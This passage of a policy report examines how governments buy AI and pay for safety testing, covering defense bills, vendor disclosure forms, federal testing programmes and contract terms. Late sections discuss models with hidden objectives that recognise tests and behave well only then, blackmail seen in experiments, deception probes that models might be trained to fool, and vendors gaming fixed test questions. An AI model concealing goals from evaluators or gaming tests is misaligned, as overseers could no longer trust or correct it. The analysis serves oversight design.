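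Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), in June. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), it contained the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines, and would have required strict testing of high-risk military AI and barred most autonomous lethal weapons.

In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a much weaker measure on insider threats. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the department to issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting anomalies, but no contractor would have to follow it. Voluntary guidance can help a security firm explain its product to customers, though it gives them little new reason to buy.

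### The fiscal 2027 act

Any of these proposals would most likely become law through the next NDAA. Banks has described insider-threat reporting for AI contractors as part of the work on that act, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

Congress had not passed that year's defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), by mid-November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 15. Senate Democrats blocked it in July because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 and planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification before sending it to the Senate, according to *House Passes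 $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). On November 17, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to pass the act without added restrictions on chip exports.

Both versions therefore remain drafts. Basumallik and colleagues report that the drafts include terms on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, on competition in AI procurement, and on autonomous weapons. Buyers could learn from these incident reports which products fail, but the terms would not by themselves require vendors to test anything.

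Some of the House's purchasing reforms could weaken new AI conditions. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House would limit which clauses of the FAR and the defense supplement apply to commercial products. A language model sold to the public is a commercial product, so a future AI security clause might not apply to it unless the law or the department made an exception. The House would also create a team to deal with a backlog of changes to the defense supplement, and Section 1513 would add to that backlog.

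The department's funding for AI testing this year is also unsettled. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported on November 23 that Congress had not yet agreed on appropriations for fiscal 2027.

### The department as the paying customer

The department can also create demand directly by hiring a testing firm. It then does not have to write a rule, wait for vendors to comply, or guess how much of their spending is new.

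The Defense Department was arranging to buy AI testing before Congress passed any of the provisions above. In February 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which soon became part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, signed blanket purchase agreements with 79 vendors for testing and evaluating AI, with a combined ceiling of $249 million. Such agreements settle terms in advance but do not commit the government to any order, so actual spending may have been far lower.

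Two later projects dealt with language models. In February 2024 the office chose Scale AI to develop a way of testing them for military use, under a one-year contract with no announced price. In January 2025 it reported the results of a red-teaming pilot run by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models on summarising medical notes and answering patients' questions, and recorded over 800 possible faults and biases.

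In the pilot, the department bought testing directly. It chose which use to test, supplied testers who knew military medicine, and received findings about its own risks. A documentation rule could not have produced those findings, because the developer's model card would not have shown how a chatbot handled a military doctor's notes.

Direct purchasing has so far accounted for more traceable spending than the rules, although the clearest figure is a spending ceiling. The rules are too new to have produced much spending. Sections 1512 and 1533 bind the department, section 1513 will cost vendors money only once it becomes a contract requirement, and the October templates mostly call for documentation. Some contractors may already be preparing for section 1513, but that spending would be part of their general security budgets, which outsiders cannot see.

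By a rough calculation, section 1513 might add $800,000 to $20 million in demand for assurance over the life of the four 2025 contracts. That is the range if the department spends the full $800 million allowed, assurance takes 1% to 5% of the price ($8 million to $40 million), and 10% to 50% of that spending is new. These percentages are the same guesses as in the earlier formula. The total could be much higher if the department insisted on the level of protection used for national security systems, which can require new buildings and vetted staff.

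Direct purchasing has its own weakness because the buyer can stop buying. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of weapons and other military systems and reports the results to Congress. Its staff fell from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department.

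That yearly saving is larger than the ceiling of the 2022 agreements for AI testing, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the office oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software. Its staff are among the people who insist on a realistic test when a programme is late and over budget. With fewer of them, the armed services might hire more outside testers, or they might test less. Less testing seems more likely where nobody else has the authority to demand it.

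Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act now bars the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. The Army could ask one of these teams to try altering the manuals its maintenance assistant relies on.

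## What vendors disclose when public buyers ask

State and local governments were asking AI vendors for documentation before OMB drew up its current federal list, and researchers have now studied the answers. The effort began in 2023, when San José asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies hesitated to say. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, staff at other agencies had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies met that November to work on it together, forming the group that became the GovAI Coalition. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members across over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to make it an independent non-profit (Andrews, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, 2026).

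The GovAI Coalition's main tool is the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. It covers training data, test conditions, performance, known biases, the conditions in which a system works badly, and whether a customer can stay on the old model after an update. It also asks whether the vendor or "an independent party" has studied the system's bias, accuracy or disparate impact, but a vendor can answer no and still submit a complete form.

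### What 39 vendors wrote

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each form in four areas, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of one meant little or no relevant information, two meant partial information and three meant specifics. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

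Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten got the middle score, and the other seven gave specifics. On evaluation and testing, 22 forms again got the lowest score, and no vendor earned the top score for its answer about performance metrics.

Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a metric but gave no number. Some of the other vendors gave results, but none had tested its product on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two products on the same questions. Many vendors also left the question about their responsible-AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was "in progress".

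These vendors had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so others may well disclose less. But the scores cover only what vendors put on the form, and some may have told individual buyers more. The rubric's designers also did not intend it for a form with many questions, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which score. They use the scores to identify patterns across vendors, not to judge particular products.

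### Two answers that a buyer cannot check

One vendor of a chatbot for government staff reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, and defined a precise answer as one that is correct and addresses what the user asked. This was one of the better disclosures, and the researchers gave it two points out of three.

Suppose a county benefits office is thinking of buying this chatbot. It does not know who wrote the test questions, how many there were or what they were about. If nine in ten concerned office hours and the chatbot got 85% of those right, it could reach 79.5% overall while answering only 30% of the questions about eligibility correctly. On a test with equal numbers of each, the same chatbot would score 57.5%. The number of questions matters too. With only 200, chance alone could plausibly put the true figure anywhere from about 74% to 85%. (The question mix and the count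 are illustrative, because the vendor disclosed neither.)

Another vendor sold software that recognises objects in pictures of city streets. When asked about its training data, it wrote that it had combined in-house and commercial datasets, "collected with proprietary methods", and that its practice was legal and exceeded industry standards. This would not help a city with long winters find out whether the pictures included snow. The researchers gave the answer one point.

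The coalition's form comes with an example, completed for an imaginary company, that discloses performance more fully. The company names the public collection of audio clips it used, says how it divided them between training and testing, and reports a mediocre score of 0.357 on one measure. A buyer with the right staff could rerun that test. But in the field for the methods and results of any independent study, the company says only that it has one and can provide the results on request, so a real vendor that copied the example would leave out the evidence a buyer most needs.

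### Why vendors disclose so little

This is partly because buyers and vendors want different things from the form. Agency staff told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted to judge whether a system was safe and suitable. Vendors also wanted to attract customers, and since the coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable public registry, a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. When asked for performance metrics, another wrote that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which may matter to a buyer but doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

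Most of the vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would help them stand out. However, one city finance specialist did not care how a system worked as long as it solved the problem.

Vendors also see risks in candour. Several assumed that rivals could use public-records requests to obtain anything they wrote. This worried small firms without legal departments most. One vendor said it would leave its methods off the form because "that's our edge". Others could not answer fully because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training data. Some suggested adding standard entries for the most common models, so that integrators would not each have to describe the same one.

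Finally, many buyers cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports an interview with a privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for a common statistical measure of accuracy, then did not know whether the reported figures were good. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate. Agencies therefore often rely on certificates for general security and management practices, which cover how a company is run rather than how its model behaves.

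A vendor can therefore satisfy the form by having its sales staff spend an afternoon on it, without paying for any new safety work.

### Purchases in which nobody asks

Many purchases never reach the stage at which an agency would send out a form. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and concluded that cities mostly acquire AI without a competitive solicitation. The interviewees described several other routes:

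- An employee buys a subscription with a city purchasing card, because the price is below the amount at which the city requires competing offers.
- Staff use a free tool, or a company or university donates one. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
- The city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated, which officials call piggybacking.
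- A vendor adds AI features to software the city already uses. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Cities' price thresholds work poorly for AI because they rest on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. Missing these purchases matters less for how much money could reach testers, since a cheap tool has no budget for testing anyway, than for safety, since a city could be using its least examined AI every day.

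Even in formal purchases, buyers often did not ask the questions or did not get answers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give wrong information. Several vendors refused to complete a FactSheet or to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, often citing intellectual property. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind a vendor's paywall, so some discovered problems only when it was too late to change the terms.

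Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, in which technology staff assess a product regardless of how the city acquires it. This can catch the free and cheap tools that a solicitation misses. The reviews worked best where reviewers could stop a purchase. In a city whose policy made the review compulsory, a vendor said basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and the technology director declined to buy. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

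The interviews are more than two years old, so practice may have improved since. The sample leans towards large cities and mostly misses small towns, which probably have fewer people to do such reviews.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is mainly useful for starting a conversation between the agency and the vendor, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". This answer proves nothing, but an official can now ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see and how often they overrule the system.

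A city privacy specialist described an exchange in which the vendor trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap, so it gave an imperfect but honest answer, and the two worked from there. A vendor said that, in its experience, companies that shared more with state and local governments got better opportunities.

This is a fair defence of a form that takes little effort, and it fits the finding that vendors describe a product's intended use reasonably well. But a conversation only helps if the official knows what to ask next, and small cities are short of such officials. Other buyers also gain little from it, because if 30 counties talk to the same vendor, each has to start from the beginning, and nobody has tested the product.

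The researchers accept much of this. They advise agencies not to base a technical evaluation on the form, and they advise the coalition not to award a quality certificate based on the form alone. They expect agencies to also need independent audits, trial runs or system tests.

### How disclosure could become paid work

The most direct change would be to require an outside evaluation. The form already includes a question about whether one exists, so an agency would only have to reject vendors that answer "no" for systems that affect people's benefits or liberty. Assuming an evaluation costs $60,000, testers would earn about $2.3 million if all 39 vendors in the study had to buy one. Some vendors could not afford it, though. One of those interviewed was a one-person company, and several others had at most 50 staff.

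Scoring vendors' answers would be a gentler approach. One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten employees rated each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. If "evidence of performance" were among the criteria, a vendor that had tested its product properly would gain points over one that had not. Evaluators might still reward a long, confident answer that nobody has verified. An agency could reduce this risk by giving points only when the vendor names the test data, the measure, the result and who ran the test.

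*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to turn principles into terms of this kind. An agency restates a principle such as human oversight as something the product must do, then uses it as a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing bids or a test the product must pass before launch. In a case-handling system, oversight might mean that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper leaves trying it out to others. Of the three uses, the pre-launch test is the most likely to create paid work, because someone has to run it before the agency accepts the product.

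IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out steps for buyers of AI and automated decision systems, from defining the problem and evaluating the vendor and its product to negotiating and monitoring the contract. A county that followed it would have a natural point at which to reject an unsupported claim of 79.5%. But the process is general, so the county would still have to decide how many wrong answers are too many. The standard is most likely to create work for outside assessors if agencies write it into their solicitations and lack the staff to carry out the evaluation steps themselves.

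Agencies could also share the cost of checking. Twenty counties could each pay $3,000 towards a $60,000 evaluation that none of them would buy alone. But each county would rather wait for another to pay and then read the report.

The GovAI Coalition has some of what this would require. An early plan for its vendor registry, described in coalition slides, would have let agencies report and review the products they had used. By August 2025 members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, according to a later coalition presentation, and the coalition has since opened a shared contract hub with the company Pavilion. Agencies that join such a contract seldom renegotiate it, so they all benefit if the first agency to sign included a testing clause, and usually go without one if it didn't. As a non-profit, the coalition can also seek philanthropic money, which could pay for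 a first round of shared tests.

### California's rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, California began requiring companies bidding for state contracts to submit a fact sheet detailing any generative AI they would use or supply. Officials assured worried vendors that they would not use it to punish them, as GovTech reported in *CDT, DGS to Begin Requiring Vendors to Report Generative AI*. The state later dropped the form.

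California abolished the form in early 2025, according to the Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Bidders now only have to notify the state in writing if they will supply generative AI or use it in a way that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The agency's chief information officer must then assess the risk. If that assessment and a consultation with the state technology department point to moderate or high risk, the contract must include special terms, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

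The notice carries a firmer penalty than the coalition's form. The California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025) requires the clause in every written solicitation, whatever the state is buying, and warns that a bidder that conceals its use of AI risks disqualification. Vendors write less than before, however, and civil servants do the assessment. The change may well have made purchases safer, since an official now has to form a judgement, but it gives vendors little reason to hire a tester.

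On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (State of California, 2026) gave two departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications that the state "may" add to its contracting. Companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. It is unclear whether the state has adopted any of these certifications. Companies would still be vouching for themselves, as they do on the FactSheet, although a signed attestation might make them more careful about what they claim.

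In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could help build a supply of outside assessors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines of May 1, 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and December 1, 2027 for the next step on auditors. Neither law sets purchasing rules, but once the registry exists, a county that wants an outside evaluation could ask for a registered auditor instead of judging for itself which firms are competent.

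New York City has gone further on automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of these tools and specifies how auditors must measure bias. But the law regulates employers that use the tools and does not set terms for companies that sell AI to the city.

California may eventually require outside testing by regulation too. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would require AI companies to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but if the legislature adopted them, developers would have to pay for outside tests whether or not they sold to governments. A county that then asked for the test report would get much better evidence than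 the FactSheet provides, but its request would create little new work because the developer would already have the report.

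## Who does the testing, and which safety properties a test can establish

A benefits agency that wants stronger evidence about a chatbot than the vendor's description can have the vendor test it, pay an outside firm to do so, or ask a government laboratory. Each tester has its own reasons to produce a misleading result.

| Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | What can distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
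| The vendor | The vendor, which adds the cost to its price | The vendor, which decides what to show the agency | The vendor wants the sale, so it may choose easy tests or leave out poor results |
| An outside firm hired by the vendor | The vendor | The vendor first, then usually the agency | The firm wants the vendor's next order |
| An outside firm hired by the agency | The agency | The agency, which may share them | The firm may look for faults that justify more testing, or lack access to the model |
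| A government laboratory | Taxpayers | Officials, and the public if they publish | Political pressure and small budgets |

An outside assessor's independence depends largely on who hires it. If the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, a strict firm risks losing the next contract to a lenient one. It is unclear how much this distorts AI testing in practice.

A vendor can also mislead an agency with reports from honest firms. Suppose the agency requires at least 950 correct answers out of 1,000, and the chatbot answers 94.5% of claimants' questions correctly. If one firm draws 1,000 questions at random and marks them fairly, the chatbot has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor hires three firms, each drawing its own 1,000 questions, and shows the agency only the best report, the chance rises to about 60%. The agency can prevent this by hiring the tester itself, as the Defense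 Department did for its red-teaming pilot, or by requiring the vendor to hand over every report it commissioned.

### How test design changes the score

Even a tester who breaks no rules has a lot of freedom. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions from British MPs to the prime minister into 21 policy topics, then compared its labels with those of human coders. The study used eight configurations that different organisations might reasonably choose, such as prompts with or without worked examples.

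Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the configurations, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. For example, when an MP asked for help for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis, five configurations labelled the question law and crime, and three labelled it social welfare. Even over five identical runs of the default configuration, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once.

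The default configuration scored 69.6% on the full set of questions and 79.0% when Yorke kept only those on which all eight configurations agreed, though no labels had changed. A vendor could raise its score the same way and say it had removed ambiguous questions. Agreement didn't prove that the labels were right, because on 191 questions all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

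Yorke also tried a rule that would send an answer to a human reviewer if its confidence score fell below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. At those rates, caseworkers for a benefits chatbot that handles 10,000 questions a month would have to check between 90 and 4,100 answers. Part of the spread arose because the procedure sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. A contract that required only "human review of uncertain answers" would still allow that procedure.

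The experiment covers one task and one model, and newer models may vary less. But the effect of dropping difficult questions doesn't depend on the model's age. An agency can guard against it by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every one.

### What British and EU rules leave open

Yorke examined 19 UK and 18 EU documents that set out how public bodies should check AI. Both sets call for testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human review where the stakes are high. They mostly leave the choice of measure and pass mark to whoever is responsible for the test.

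The British documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI. One testing framework gives an example threshold of reviewers finding more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A guide from the audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. Neither document sets a limit on how much the runs may disagree.

The EU's AI Act makes the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, responsible for more of the testing. The provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. For many of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also assesses whether its own system complies. Other systems may need an outside assessor. A public body that builds a tool on a purchased model can itself become the provider and take on these duties.

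European agencies can go further through their contracts. The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for buying AI come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. A community of public buyers updated them in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses turn duties like those in the AI Act, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, into contractual promises that the buyer can enforce. But the buyer and supplier still have to fill in the accuracy level themselves, a decision that Yorke found the official documents leave open.

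### Testing by the US government

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations submit a private dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the data. The data stay secret, so developers can't train their models on them. NIST then publishes the scores of each model by name, with measures of uncertainty.

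The programme is still tiny, having begun with three tests and results from one model. All three involve analysing images, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests but has set no dates. In principle, the benefits agency could submit its 1,000 questions and learn which models answer them best. It would still have to test the finished chatbot, which GSA's clause allows.

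Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates advanced models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has also agreed to help GSA evaluate AI on USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to AI models and helps agencies buy them. Executive Gov reports that CAISI will supply guidelines for testing before launch and tools for measuring performance afterwards. An agency with few experts could include both in a contract.

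The centre has little money for this. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). At $300,000 a person, the entire budget would pay for only 33 specialists. The centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others think a closer link to the president might bring more funding.

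A third effort, on hacking, comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

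The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the measures or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do the assessments. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, which would largely remove that conflict of interest. This arrangement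 would create little business for commercial testing firms, though, because the government would be paying centres it already funds.

### Does government testing replace private testing?

An agency that can look up a model's score for free has less reason to pay for the same test. But a published method can help private firms. In August 2026 NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals, and invited comments from procurement specialists, among others. If NIST finishes the framework, the benefits agency could ask three testing firms to quote for an evaluation that follows it, and compare their prices more easily than if each firm used its own method.

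Because the cyber test is classified, an ordinary contracting officer can't include it in a solicitation, and a testing firm can't sell it. Similarly, agencies can't use CAISI's results because CAISI doesn't share them.

With its present testing staff, the government is more likely to influence what private firms sell than to replace them. A few dozen specialists might examine each leading model before release, but they couldn't also check how hundreds of agencies configure those models and connect them to their own records.

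### Which safety properties can a contract specify?

Some safety properties are much easier to write into a contract than others. The table ranks six of them, from easiest to hardest, with terms the benefits agency might use. The figures are illustrative, and the ranking is a matter of judgement.

| Property | Possible contract term | What a pass leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | The vendor deletes all claimants' records within 30 days of the contract's end | Whether a copy survives where the auditor did not look |
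| Accuracy on a defined task | The chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 secret questions correctly | How it answers questions unlike those in the test |
| Measured bias | Its accuracy in Spanish is within three percentage points of its accuracy in English | Whether it is unfair to groups nobody compared |
| Resistance to known attacks | It reveals no claimant's record in 1,000 attempts by listed methods | Whether a new method would work |
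| Behaviour after updates | It passes the same tests again before each new version goes live | Whether something outside the tests got worse, or the developer made an unannounced change |
| Absence of hidden objectives | No adequate term exists | Whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test |

Data handling is the easiest property to test because an auditor can inspect storage systems and access records without having to predict what a model will write. Accuracy is also easy to specify once somebody has written the questions and agreed on the right answers. Bias is harder because the agency must first choose a definition of fairness. A chatbot that is equally accurate in English and Spanish might still be more likely to wrongly discourage Spanish speakers from claiming, if most of its mistakes in English encouraged ineligible people to claim. The test also has to be large, because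 even with 1,000 different questions in each language and a true accuracy of 95% in both, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly two percentage points.

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the agency can be 95% confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. But attackers look for methods the agency didn't test, so the agency would have to keep paying someone to add new attacks. Repeating the tests after an update has the same weaknesses, and it works only if the agency learns of the update in time.

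### Can a test rule out hidden objectives?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. For example, a chatbot that had learned to keep conversations short might discourage people from claiming benefits, but answer properly when a question looked like a test.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of watching a model's outputs can establish that it has no such objective. The paper calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

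Their main argument is that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on the hiding:

odds of a hidden objective after a pass = odds before × (chance that a model with one passes ÷ chance that a model without one passes)

Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and models without one always pass. If the test reveals the objective half the time, a pass cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. If a model with a hidden objective always recognises the test and behaves well, a pass leaves the risk at 1%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the second.

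The argument is therefore fully convincing only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their situation, and could distinguish a test from real use. This supports their concern about concealment, but the experiments were themselves behavioural tests, and they detected the blackmail. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous tendency, but they are much weaker evidence that it has none.

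Seth and Sankarapu accept this difference. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for limits on bias and for showing that a model has a particular ability, but not for showing the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They also compare 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents by how much access to a model testers would need to check the documents' safety claims. Outside testers with the access they normally get could not fully check the claims in any of the seven cases the paper examines most closely. This comparison is less solid than the main argument, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and had to judge for themselves what access testers should be able to obtain.

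Regulators already accept statistical evidence of safety for aircraft and medical devices, which could be a reason to accept it for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what they can do. This distinction is reasonable. Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI system might also behave differently during an inspection.

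### Looking inside the model

An alternative is to examine the model's internal workings. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity, for example to detect when the model is being deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even if a probe worked this well on the benefits chatbot, staff would have to check about 100 false alarms for each deceptive answer it caught if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive.

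An outside tester also needs access to the model's weights to run a probe, but OMB advises agencies, where practicable, not to demand them. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that would keep the weights inside a secure computing environment. A verifier would check a developer's claim in three ways: by running a probe, by experimentally disabling parts of the model, and by comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent party would set minimum scores in advance, and the verifier would publish the result even if the claim failed. The last two rules would also be useful in ordinary contracts, because they stop a vendor from negotiating a low pass mark or withholding a bad result.

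The trial would not establish whether a model has hidden objectives, though. It covers only claims that a verifier can check on a fixed set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Some of its methods are feasible today on models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but not yet on the largest ones. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to look good when probed, and that research on models' internals isn't mature enough to solve this problem by itself.

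For the benefits agency, it may be more practical to limit what the chatbot can do. If the chatbot can't alter claimants' records and caseworkers read a sample of its conversations, a hidden objective can do less damage. A contract can specify these controls, and a tester can check them without knowing the model's objectives. The controls reduce the risk only while they work, and they wouldn't stop every bad answer from reaching a claimant.

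### What cheap AI research labour changes

Faults that a test reveals are becoming easier to fix, because AI agents can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

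The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, which makes the AI that did the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of the agents' research, or $22 an hour, including model training. A human specialist at $150 an hour would cost almost seven times as much.

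This makes a measurable contract target more powerful. If the benefits chatbot answers 930 test questions correctly and the contract requires 950, the vendor can set agents to work on the shortfall. Suppose the repair would take an engineer 400 hours at $150 an hour, or $60,000. Agents that needed the same number of hours at $22 an hour would cost $8,800. A vendor that would have risked losing the contract at the higher price might do the work at the lower one. Spending would then be a poor measure of how much safety work the requirement had produced, because the same repair would cost 85% less. Repairs to a very large model could cost far more, since the agents may have to retrain it many times.

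The agents also make it easier to pass a test without solving the problem it is meant to detect. If the vendor has the agency's 1,000 questions, agents can tune the chatbot until it answers those correctly but still misleads claimants who phrase things differently. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. Chen and colleagues used a separate benchmark for a similar reason. As repairs get cheaper, agencies could spend a larger share of their money on people who write good new tests and check that the agents haven't passed them without fixing the problem.

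Cheap agent labour helps least with hidden objectives, because a contract can't give the agents a reliable score to improve. Agents told to lower a model's score on a deception benchmark might make the model more honest, or might teach it to avoid only the kinds of deception that benchmarks detect. Tests on unfamiliar examples make the second outcome less likely, but a model that had learned to recognise tests in general could pass those too.

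## How much bargaining power the buyer has, and how it uses it

A vendor will accept an expensive testing clause only if it wants the contract badly enough. The US government is a small customer for the developers of the leading AI models, though it has other ways to pressure them.

### The government's share of AI revenue

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The federal government spends roughly that much each year on all its information technology.

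The Pentagon's best-known AI purchases are tiny by comparison. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Actual spending can be far lower. The department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its award notice, and it is unclear how much it has ordered since.

| Amount | What it measures | Share of $100 billion |
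|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Money committed to OpenAI at signing | 0.002% |
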